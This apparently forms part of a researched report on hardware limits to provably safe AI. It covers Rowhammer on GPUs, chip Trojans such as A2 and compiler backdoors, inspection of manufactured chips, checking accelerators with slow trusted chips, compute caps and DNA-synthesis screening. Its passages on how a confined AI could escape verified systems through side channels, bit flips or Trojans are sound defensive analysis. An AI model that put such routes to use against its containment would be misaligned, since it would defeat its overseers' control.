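Emissions let information out of a machine, but Rowhammer can do worse because it changes data that the proofs assume will stay the same. A verified kernel may fill in every page table correctly and still lose control if a program uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in one of them.

The evidence for Rowhammer on graphics processors is recent and uneven. Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA models with error correction off and found bit flips in a workstation model, but none in a laptop model or in the A100, a data-centre accelerator that uses a different kind of memory, stacked beside the processor. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes an attack on page tables in the same workstation model, notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the stacked memory used in servers. NVIDIA's security notice nevertheless suggests that several generations of its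 processors may be affected. Most large AI models run on processors with stacked memory, so the published attacks do not apply to them directly, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that this memory is safe.

Error correction is the main defence against bit flips. According to *GPUThor* (2026), these workstation processors appear to store 8 check bits with every 128 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. With three or more flips, the hardware may mistakenly change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. Error correction can slow the processor by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory, so some owners leave it off.

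This works very well against accidents. Suppose that each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the hardware next corrects it. The chance that three of the 136 bits in a group flip together is about

(136 × 135 × 134 / 6) × (10⁻⁹)³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²².

This figure no longer applies when an attacker repeatedly disturbs the same small area of memory, because the bit flips are then not independent. Researchers had already defeated error correction in three successive generations of ordinary computer memory, but on graphics processors of this type it stopped every known attack until September 2026, when *GPUThor* reported one that works with error correction switched on. NVIDIA recommends error correction, and it still makes attacks harder, but it isn't enough to justify assuming reliable memory in a security proof.

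Corrected errors are also a useful warning. The processor repairs a single flipped bit without interrupting the program and adds one to a counter, so a supervisor could stop a program when the count suddenly rises. On these processors, however, ordinary programs can also read the counter, which gives an attacker the kind of score that guided Thompson's algorithm. Only the supervisor should be able to read it.

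Omohundro proposed a more complete solution in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), an essay he wrote with Ben Goldhaber. Researchers would build a formal model of a memory chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour, use it to identify every dangerous access pattern, and translate programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns. This would require details that memory makers keep secret, and the safe limits vary between chips and may change as a chip ages.

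A simpler contract might achieve much of this. The manufacturer would guarantee that no bit would flip unless a program opened a row of memory more than a certain number of times between refreshes (the regular recharging of the cells). A circuit would count the openings and refresh the neighbouring rows before any row reached the limit. The 2024 revision of the DDR5 memory standard added counters of this kind. A formal model could then include the limit as a rule, though the manufacturer's guarantee would still rest on tests.

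### Why voting does not stop an adversary

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating them. The Univac I, an early computer with fragile vacuum tubes, did every calculation in two arithmetic units and flagged any disagreement. With three computers, a voting circuit can accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

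3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.001, this is about three in a million, more than 300 times better than a single computer.

The calculation does not hold if one cause can affect all three computers. Suppose they are identical and run the same program, and an adversary has a 1 percent chance of finding an input that triggers a design fault. That input makes all three give the same wrong answer. The system then fails at least 1 percent of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as the formula predicts, and adding more identical computers does not help.

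Voting is more useful against physical attacks that depend on the individual chip. Rowhammer flips different bits in different memory chips, so a program that corrupted one computer would probably produce a different result on the others, and the vote would expose it. Using processors and memory from several manufacturers also gives some protection against shared design faults. But an adversary could look for an attack that works on all the computers. Thompson proposed a similar search for circuits that would work on any chip of the same type, scoring each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

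Voting makes secrecy worse. If each computer holds the same secret and leaks it with probability p, the secret escapes when any one of them leaks, which has the probability

1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 3p.

With p = 0.001, three computers leak almost three times as often as one. A designer who adds copies to protect against wrong answers has to strengthen the shielding of each.

### A lock with a proof

Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay suggests projects that would extend proof to physical objects, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Designers would simulate both the lock and the methods of picking it, then verify human designs or have AI generate new ones. In an ordinary lock, the pins that sense the key's shape also check it, so a picker can feel when a pin reaches the right height. Omohundro would have one part sense the key's shape and another, out of the picker's reach, compare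 it with the correct pattern. This is close to noninterference, since nothing the picker can feel is allowed to depend on the correct pattern until the lock opens.

Metal parts vary slightly in size, so Omohundro's proofs would use enclosures, which are ranges guaranteed to contain the true values. For example, if an opening is 10.00 to 10.02 millimetres wide and the bar that fills it is 9.97 to 9.99, the gap is between 0.01 and 0.05 millimetres. If a 0.04-millimetre wire could defeat the lock, the proof fails because this range includes gaps wide enough for the wire. But if the two parts vary only because they expand together with temperature, the gap is always 0.03 millimetres and the wire never fits. A better proof would track this relationship. Another participant in the discussion objected that tracking every relationship takes exponential time in complex systems. However, that participant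 was discussing neural networks, and a lock has far fewer parts.

Picking may be harder to define. It is only one of six ways to defeat a lock listed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Another is impressioning, in which the attacker turns a blank key in the lock, files it where the pins leave marks, and repeats this until it fits. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes how a hobbyist opened a supposedly unpickable lock this way in a little over an hour. The lock's designer had added a plastic pin to prevent impressioning, but it caused the hobbyist little trouble. The lock had no formal proof, so its failure doesn't count against Omohundro's method, but it does show what a proof limited to picking could miss. According to a reader's comment on the article, an earlier lock by another maker had copied the key's shape to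 separate pins, much as Omohundro suggests. Hackaday notes that an expert found several easy ways to defeat that lock too.

For the most important infrastructure, Omohundro wants proofs that hold against anything that obeys the laws of physics, including an attacker who weakens steel during manufacture. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that such a proof only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

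*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by Quinn Dougherty, takes a similar position from inside the field. It argues that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Dougherty treats verification as one layer of defence among several, and expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could still escape from a verified system through side channels. He reports that Omohundro would prefer to try to close the gap between the specification and the world. The evolved circuits support Dougherty's view, since their builders could examine the hardware directly and still could not list everything that affected it. A lock is a fairer test of Omohundro's approach, because its designers can choose a simple mechanism and leave out anything they can't model.

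Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro said he was not into betting and was saying that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed that the design must be public before anyone tries to pick the lock and must allow at least 1,000 different keys.

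| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design, or its proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| Someone picks a verified lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts and failed | Goldhaber wins |
| Nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks | Each gives half the stake to charity |

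An attacker who spent ten seconds on each of the required 1,000 keys could try them all in less than three hours. A proof that the lock reveals nothing about its key would not prevent this, so the proof would have to assume many more keys or define picking to exclude trying every key. The two bettors left disputes of this kind to the team that runs the forum where they made the bet.

Leaving aside the outcomes that end in a donation, Goldhaber needed a chance of at least 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, to break even. He later put his chance below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. In early December 2026 the bet was still open, with less than four weeks left to produce a verified design and three locks, and no such design seems to have been published.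 If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be little evidence about whether such a proof is possible. It will show that nobody finished one of the simplest physical projects on Omohundro's list despite more than two years of rapid progress in AI theorem proving.

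## Whether the manufactured chip matches the verified design

Lau's proofs cover the design of a processor. They apply to a finished chip only if the design tools and the factory reproduced that design faithfully. Most companies that design chips own no advanced factory, so they send their design files to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. An attacker could sabotage a chip during manufacture, and its parts are too small to see.

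### From design text to delivered chip

Designers describe a chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog, specifying how the contents of its registers change in each clock cycle. As *ATTRITION* (2022) outlines, a synthesis tool translates this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a file of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints the layers onto a silicon wafer.

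| Stage | What engineers can prove or check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design text | That it follows the instruction set or isolates programs | The formal rule and the meaning of the language |
| Netlist | That the gates compute what the text specifies | The checking tool |
| Layout | That it matches the netlist and meets spacing and timing rules | The checking tools and the electrical models of the gates |
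| Masks and wafers | That sample chips look right under a microscope | The foundry |
| Testing and packaging | That chips give the right outputs for chosen inputs | The testing company, and that no untested input matters |
| Delivery | That seals and signatures are intact | Whoever handled the chip |

The first three stages produce files, so proof can cover them. From the masks onwards, the evidence comes from measurement.

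Engineers usually run an equivalence checker, which searches for a proof that the netlist and the design text compute the same thing. Lööw (2021) points out that they then have to trust only the checker, not the synthesis tool. But two tools may interpret the same Verilog differently, because the current standard defines how to simulate a design but not how to turn it into gates. A theorem proved with one tool may therefore not hold for another tool's netlist. Lööw's Verilog compiler, Lutsig, avoids this problem for part of the language. It is verified in a proof assistant, so a theorem about the design text also holds for the netlist. Lutsig targets rearrangeable chips like the one in the tone experiment, and unverified tools still do the placement and routing.

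AI can now write circuits together with proofs, at least for small designs. *CktFormalizer* (2026) proves, for example, that a circuit that detects a rising signal matches its specification for every possible input. Of its designs that passed simulation as text, 88 percent still passed after layout on one benchmark, and all did on another.

### Corrupted compilers and corrupted design tools

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how the corrupted compiler that Omohundro recalled keeps its back door out of the source code. The trick works because a compiled compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. For example, C programmers write \v for the vertical tab character, whose number is 11. Someone must first put that number into the compiler's source. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because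 the installed compiler already translates \v into 11. Each compiled version then passes the number on to the next, although it no longer appears anywhere in the source.

Thompson used the same method for two pieces of malicious code. One recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a password Thompson knows. The other recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the new copy. After compiling this version of the compiler once, Thompson could delete both pieces from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source would still contain them. Thompson expected such bugs to be harder to find at lower levels, and wrote that a well-made microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

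*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a test for this attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final output should match its binary bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to pass the test.

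Chip-design tools offer the same opportunity because each one handles the whole design. *TPAD* (2015) considers a chip with extra circuits that check the main ones. A corrupted tool that handles both could alter them together so that the check still passes. *TPAD* therefore runs synthesis separately on the two parts, so that no tool has the complete design. An outsider may also be able to take over an uncorrupted tool. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) demonstrates that a malicious design file, when opened in a vulnerable tool, can seize control of the computer running it.

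Wheeler's test needs the design tool's source code, which suppliers of commercial tools rarely publish. Equivalence checking seems the better defence because it examines the tool's output. seL4's binary proof removes the need to trust the compiler in a similar way. The checker should come from a different supplier than the design tool, or produce a proof that a small independent program can verify.

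### A Trojan that testing missed

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. If the foundry makes the change, comparing the designers' files can't reveal it. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of *A2*, in which Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built such a Trojan into a real processor. It connects a capacitor, which stores charge, to a wire that ordinary programs seldom switch. Each switch adds a little charge, which leaks away within microseconds. An attacker's program switches the wire often enough for the charge to reach a threshold, and the circuit then changes the bit that records whether the processor is in user or supervisor mode. This gives the program full control of the machine, even if the kernel has been formally verified.

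The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. The Trojan took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. Its trigger fits into a single added gate, whereas a version built from ordinary digital logic needed 91.

Functional testing runs a chip on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones, so it misses a Trojan that stays inactive during the test. Even a simple digital Trojan can wait for one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion random numbers per second would need

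2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 585 years on average, to hit it. Simulating the original design would not help either, because the Trojan was not in it. Measurements of power and speed look for physical traces, but these were tiny. By simulation, one version of the trigger drew about 5 billionths of a watt, while the processor's normal consumption fluctuated by up to 3 millionths. The Trojan delayed one signal by about a picosecond in a clock cycle of 4,000.

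Yang and colleagues designed the chip's layout themselves, so they knew which wires to use. They argue that a foundry could identify those wires from the layout with standard tools. This seems plausible if the processor's design is published, but harder if it is secret.

An attacker can also alter the doping, or chemical treatment, of existing transistors without adding any circuitry. Such Trojans are harder to find under a microscope, but Yang and colleagues note that they can only use the circuits already there. This makes it hard to give them a complicated trigger, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose them.

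Companies can search a netlist for Trojans before manufacture, for instance in parts bought from other firms. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) inserted harmless Trojan-like patterns into netlists of realistic size, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

### Comparing chips with their design files

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues published the main public test of whether a microscope can find such changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how they worked from four finished chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and the design files for each. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one member of the team altered the files. The others dissolved and ground down the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images,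 and compared them with the altered files without knowing where the changes were. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

The Bochum researchers hoped that cleaner, sharper images would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images and found a deeper cause, which is that cells with different functions have more similar patterns of vias at 28 nanometres than in older generations. Vias are vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, the researchers combined 50 examples to remove noise, then measured what share of the dots coincided with those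 of every other type that had the same width but a different function. The share averaged between 35 and 37 percent in the three older generations and 50 percent at 28 nanometres.

Five pairs matched completely at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. Most of the matching pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. A sharper image of the same features would not distinguish them.

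The new method found every cell substitution in the 2023 experiment, but at 65 nanometres it misidentified bright specks as vias.

| Generation | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

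The perfect score is less reassuring because the people who chose those swaps had not picked the most similar cells. Dorschel and colleagues show that a better-informed attacker could make every privilege check succeed in a small RISC-V processor by replacing two inverters or buffers in its layout with their lookalikes. They did not manufacture this version, and any test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed it. A version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

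Designers can fix this by telling their tools not to use the nine cell types involved. Doing so made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013 percent larger. An attacker can still insert those cells, but they no longer resemble anything that belongs in the design. The fix protects only against swaps. Dorschel and colleagues did not consider a foundry that changes doping or other process steps, and they regard defence against an unrestricted foundry as infeasible.

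Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the much newer processes used for AI accelerators, where Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes. X-rays can resolve the necessary detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. An AI accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres contains 32 million squares of 5 by 5 micrometres, so imaging them all at one hour each would take about 3,700 years.

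Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, emphasise that X-rays can image a chip without destroying it. For now, this is practical for checking a few critical areas but not a whole accelerator.

### How many chips to destroy

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If the inspection always recognises an alteration, the chance of finding an altered chip follows the same formula as for the random checks of data-centre records described earlier.

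| Altered chips | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 percent | About 300,000 |

The last row assumes a very large supply. If a delivery of 100,000 chips contained exactly one altered chip, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

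An attacker who changes a mask alters every chip made with it, so one thorough inspection is enough to find a visible change, but all 300 inspections would miss an invisible swap. Altering only a few chips takes extra effort, such as making a second set of masks, but *TPAD* says a foundry could produce a limited number of corrupted chips alongside clean ones.

Opening a chip for inspection destroys it, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and must use chips that nobody has opened. Sampling is therefore most useful where an attacker needs many corrupted chips, for example to evade limits on a large training run. It helps much less with a processor that supervises a confined AI, where one bad chip may be enough.

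### Chips that are easier to check

Tegmark and Omohundro call for "Design for Transparency", meaning hardware built so that the available sensors are guaranteed to detect a certain level of tampering. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) offers a practical step in this direction. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths slightly longer than visible red, so a digital camera without its infrared filter can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. If the package leaves the back exposed, this works even after assembly, and the owner can inspect the same chip that will be used.

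The images resolve details of about a micrometre, while a gate in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so they show memory blocks and large areas of logic but not single gates. Huang would combine them with a self-test that computes a checksum from the chip's internal state. A Trojan could produce the right checksum only with extra circuits, and a well-designed test would make those circuits large enough for the camera to detect. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres. The method needs testing against real Trojans, and the camera would not detect doping changes.

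The method suits small security chips with published designs, such as a guarantee processor. But it conflicts with the sealed enclosures described earlier, which keep out inspectors as well as attackers. Inspectors could photograph the chip before sealing it in, but they would then depend on the seal.

Buyers can also order the same design from rival foundries, run the chips side by side, and stop the system whenever their outputs differ. A Trojan that changed one chip's output would then be detected, unless the other chip contained a matching Trojan. The circuit that compares the outputs is simple enough to be made in an old factory and inspected. This arrangement does not detect a fault in the shared design, or a Trojan that leaks a secret without changing any output. It also requires more than one foundry that can make the chip, and few companies can make the most advanced chips.

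### Slow chips that check fast ones

A government could instead make critical chips in its own, older factory. In a 2016 talk, Wahby and colleagues estimated that this could reduce performance by a factor of up to 100 million, counting speed, chip area and energy together. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2015) proposes using the slow, trusted chip only as a checker. A fast, untrusted chip does the computation and proves the result correct by responding to random queries about the intermediate steps. If the result is wrong, the responses will almost certainly be inconsistent.

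The two chips together have to use fewer resources than the trusted chip would use doing the work alone. Wahby and colleagues designed hardware for both, called Zebra, and found that it met this standard for a class of real computations. However, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) notes that the calculation left out precomputation, the work needed to prepare the checks. In other systems of the time, producing a proof of this kind took roughly ten million times as much work as the original computation.

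AI has an advantage here, because most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is unusually easy to check. Suppose that a fast chip multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a list *r* of *n* random whole numbers, each from a million possible values, and tests whether

A(B*r*) = C*r*.

Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced this kind of test in 1977. With exact arithmetic, a wrong product C passes with a probability of at most one in a million. The multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations and the check about 6*n*², so for *n* = 10,000 the check takes about 1/3,300 as many operations, and it adds no work for the fast chip.

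An H100 accelerator could do about 1,000 such multiplications per second. To check them all, the trusted chip would have to perform 600 billion operations per second. It would also have to read about 600 gigabytes per second, if entries of A and B take one byte and those of C take four. Graphics processors of the 28-nanometre generation, sold around 2013, could read roughly half that much. A checker made with a process whose chips researchers have already inspected under a microscope could therefore probably verify a random half of the results, which would soon expose repeated tampering.

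This is a favourable case. Accelerators usually round their results, so the checker would have to tolerate small differences, and a Trojan might hide changes within that tolerance. Checking also saves less computation when one of the matrices is narrow, as when a model answers only a few requests at once. A Trojan that computes everything correctly while sending out a key by radio would pass every check, so the trusted chip should hold the keys and control the connection to the outside.

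## Limiting the machines that make chips, DNA and other products

Even a perfectly isolated AI can do harm through its permitted outputs, for example if someone uses one of its answers to make something dangerous in a laboratory. And isolation protects only against AI that runs on isolated computers. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the weights of a powerful Meta language model leaked within a week of the company sharing them with researchers, and anyone with a copy can run the model on ordinary hardware. They therefore also want limits on the machines that turn designs into objects.

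Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Their scheme would put a check at every stage: the chip would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

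Limits on what machines can make are easier to enforce when there are few machines to watch and the forbidden product is easy to define. Advanced chips come from a handful of large factories, but a DNA synthesizer fits on a laboratory bench, and no simple test distinguishes dangerous sequences from useful ones.

### A few companies make advanced chips

The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use commercially to print the smallest features. It sells a few dozen a year, for roughly $200 million or more each. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make nearly all the most advanced processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the stacked memory that AI accelerators need. Chinese factories can't buy these lithography machines, so they make their accelerators with older equipment.

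In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments could enforce a cap on AI computation through these few companies. Developers would first have to measure and report the computation they use, following a common standard. Governments would then cap the computation for training a model, which limits how capable it becomes, and for running it, which limits how fast it works. They would enforce the caps through laws and through security features in the chips. Governments could also place several kinds of requirements on the manufacturers.

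| Requirement | What the manufacturer would do | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Number every accelerator and report its buyer and location | Chips sold before the register began |
| Licensed sales | Sell only to approved buyers | Resale and smuggling |
| Production cap | Make no more than a set number each year | Chips designed to fall just outside the definition |
| Monitoring | Admit inspectors to the factory | Factories in countries that have not agreed |

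A production cap is harder to check than the small number of factories suggests. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so a million accelerators need about

1,000,000 / 60 ≈ 17,000 wafers.

A large factory can process 100,000 wafers a month, so if every chip worked it could make the million chips in about five days. The same production lines also make phone processors, and an inspector who only counted wafers would not notice the difference. Counting the stacked memory as well would be better, since phone processors do not need it.

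### How small a computer would be safe?

The proposal to stop making powerful chips and remove the existing ones, mentioned in the background section, ranks five machines by judgement. Its author wanted a counterpart to nuclear criticality safety, which engineers use to calculate how much uranium they can bring together without starting a chain reaction, but no such theory exists for computers.

| Computer | Memory | Operations per second | Author's judgement |
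|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe from creating a dangerous AI by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60,000 trillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

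The argument for the Commodore 64 is that an AI would need fluent language to manipulate people, or simulations to manipulate its surroundings. A vocabulary of 20,000 words does not fit into 64 KiB without compression. Nor does a small molecular simulation with 1,000 points, nine numbers per point, four bytes per number, and a start and end state:

1,000 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes,

which is more than the 65,536 available. This comes closer to a proof than anything else in the ranking, but it requires that the computer have no disk drive, which would act as slow extra memory, and no network connection. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, was only 376 bytes long.

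At the other end, the author relies on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 20,000 trillion operations per second, and takes three times that figure to be enough for superhuman AI. The gap between the surely safe and surely dangerous machines is therefore

(6 × 10¹⁶) / (2.5 × 10⁴) = 2.4 × 10¹².

The evidence about the machines in between is weak. The author judges the Cray-1 safe partly because people have had such computers for about 50 years without creating a general AI, but this shows only what they could do with the algorithms they had. The author also calculated that Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model, in under a year. That calculation appears to use the speed of one of the 1,024 chips that Google used. The training run took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken Watson about 140 years. Running a trained model takes far less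 computation, so Watson could still be dangerous if it ran a model trained elsewhere.

People can also connect many small computers to make a large one. If a speed of D is dangerous and someone can combine N machines, the limit for each machine has to be below D / N. The author suggests allowing for a factor of at least 1,000. If Watson's speed is the danger line, the limit is

80 trillion / 1,000 = 80 billion operations per second,

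or about six Raspberry Pis. That would rule out ordinary gaming computers, whose graphics cards can nearly match Watson, and an H100 accelerator is about 12 times as fast as Watson at the precision normally used for training. Enforcing such a limit at the factory would mean giving up decades of progress in chipmaking. The author estimates that a desktop computer as fast as a Cray-1 needs features of about 0.35 micrometres, which was standard in the mid-1990s.

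### Better algorithms and chips already sold

A fixed limit on computation also weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months. If this continued, then after *t* months a developer could do with one unit of computation what had originally taken

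2^(*t*/8) units.

After five years, that compounds to a factor of about 180. A 1,000-fold safety margin would last less than seven years. The halving might slow if researchers had only small computers for their experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. In either case, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a factory.

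A limit on production does not affect the millions of accelerators already sold. If 5 percent of them failed each year, half would still be working after 13 years. The proposal would also remove existing chips, but its author expects that this might just create a black market. The author also concedes that an immediate ban would "throw the world into chaos" and that computing power helps people address other dangers, such as climate change. Aguirre's version would do much less harm because it leaves room for capable AI tools in science and medicine, but for the same reason it depends on setting the cap at the right level.

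The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a middle course in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. This deals with clustering by limiting the cluster instead of the single machine. A secret cluster just below the limit, working at full speed, would need

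10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach the banned amount. However, somebody would have to notice if its owner had several such clusters and combined their results.

No government seems to have adopted a cap of this kind. The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. These controls restrict who can get the chips but don't limit how many are made. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as testing and incident reports, on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer that fulfils these duties may train a model of any size.

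### One order through a DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a text file of the letters A, C, G and T. Laboratories used to order most of their DNA from companies, but many can now make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Suppose a researcher wants to make a 3,000-letter gene on a benchtop machine controlled by a provable contract, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's term for secure hardware that checks a rule before acting. The order might go through four steps.

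1. **Identity.** The researcher signs the order with a private key. The hardware checks that a recognised institution has vouched for the key and that the researcher's authorisation has not expired.
2. **Sequence check.** A screening service compares the sequence with its list of dangerous ones. If it finds no problem, it signs an approval containing a hash of the exact sequence.
3. **Permission.** The hardware checks the signature and computes the hash of the sequence waiting to be made. If the two hashes match, it opens the valves that supply the chemicals.
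4. **Record.** The hardware adds the researcher's identity, the hash and the time to a signed log, so that nobody can later alter the entry unnoticed.

Engineers could probably prove that the valves never open without a valid approval. Like the proof for the X-ray cabinet, this proof would need to cover only a few states and a small program. The secure hardware alone must control the valves, because otherwise a program on the machine's main computer could skip the check. The proof would also assume that nobody has stolen the screening service's signing key or rebuilt the machine with different valves.

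But a proof that the machine makes only approved sequences does not show that the approved sequences are harmless.

### What rule could identify a harmful order?

The simplest formal rule is that the machine may make a sequence only if no 50-letter stretch of it appears on a list of prohibited stretches. A 3,000-letter order contains 2,951 such stretches, which a computer can look up almost instantly. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible stretches, so an unrelated sequence will practically never match by chance.

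However, this rule tests what a sequence resembles, although the danger depends on what it does. A harmless relative of a dangerous organism may share some of its DNA. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by the DNA company executive Gammack, warns that AI can also redesign a protein so that it keeps its function but no longer looks like the original. The US government had planned to change its standard from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance on making the change had still not appeared. A formal rule about function would need a model of what a molecule does in the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly noted that even perfect physics does not reveal whether a molecule is toxic.

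Even a perfect model of what a DNA sequence does would not be enough to decide whether to make it. According to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments more quickly. A terrorist might want the same sequence. A rule based only on the sequence would treat both orders the same way, so the rule must also take account of the customer. At most, a machine could then enforce a rule like "make no listed sequence without a signature from the biosafety authority". This rule is precise and provable, but it leaves the judgement about harm to whoever signs.

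Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet formally specify "don't harm humans", but they argue that proofs of simpler properties are already useful. This is a good argument here, because a machine that makes nothing without permission is safer than one that fills every order it receives, as long as its owners don't treat the proof as evidence that every approved order is safe.

A machine that enforces rules exactly as written will also enforce faulty ones. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe the DAO, an investment fund run by an early smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum carried out the program as written, but the program had a bug, and attackers used it to take about $60 million. Ethereum's community then undid the theft by changing the system's software, but nobody could undo the release of a biological virus this way.

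### How well screening works today

Many DNA companies already check both sequences and customers. According to Gammack, when a sequence matches something dangerous, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Members of the main industry group, who handle an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, do this voluntarily. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and points out that a company that skips the checks may win orders that others refuse or delay.

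In one test, 36 of 38 DNA providers shipped fragments that together would have been enough to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. IFP describes its own 2025 test, in which a supplier delivered a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office without asking any questions. A short fragment is not dangerous by itself, but the delivery shows that at least one supplier did little to check its customer.

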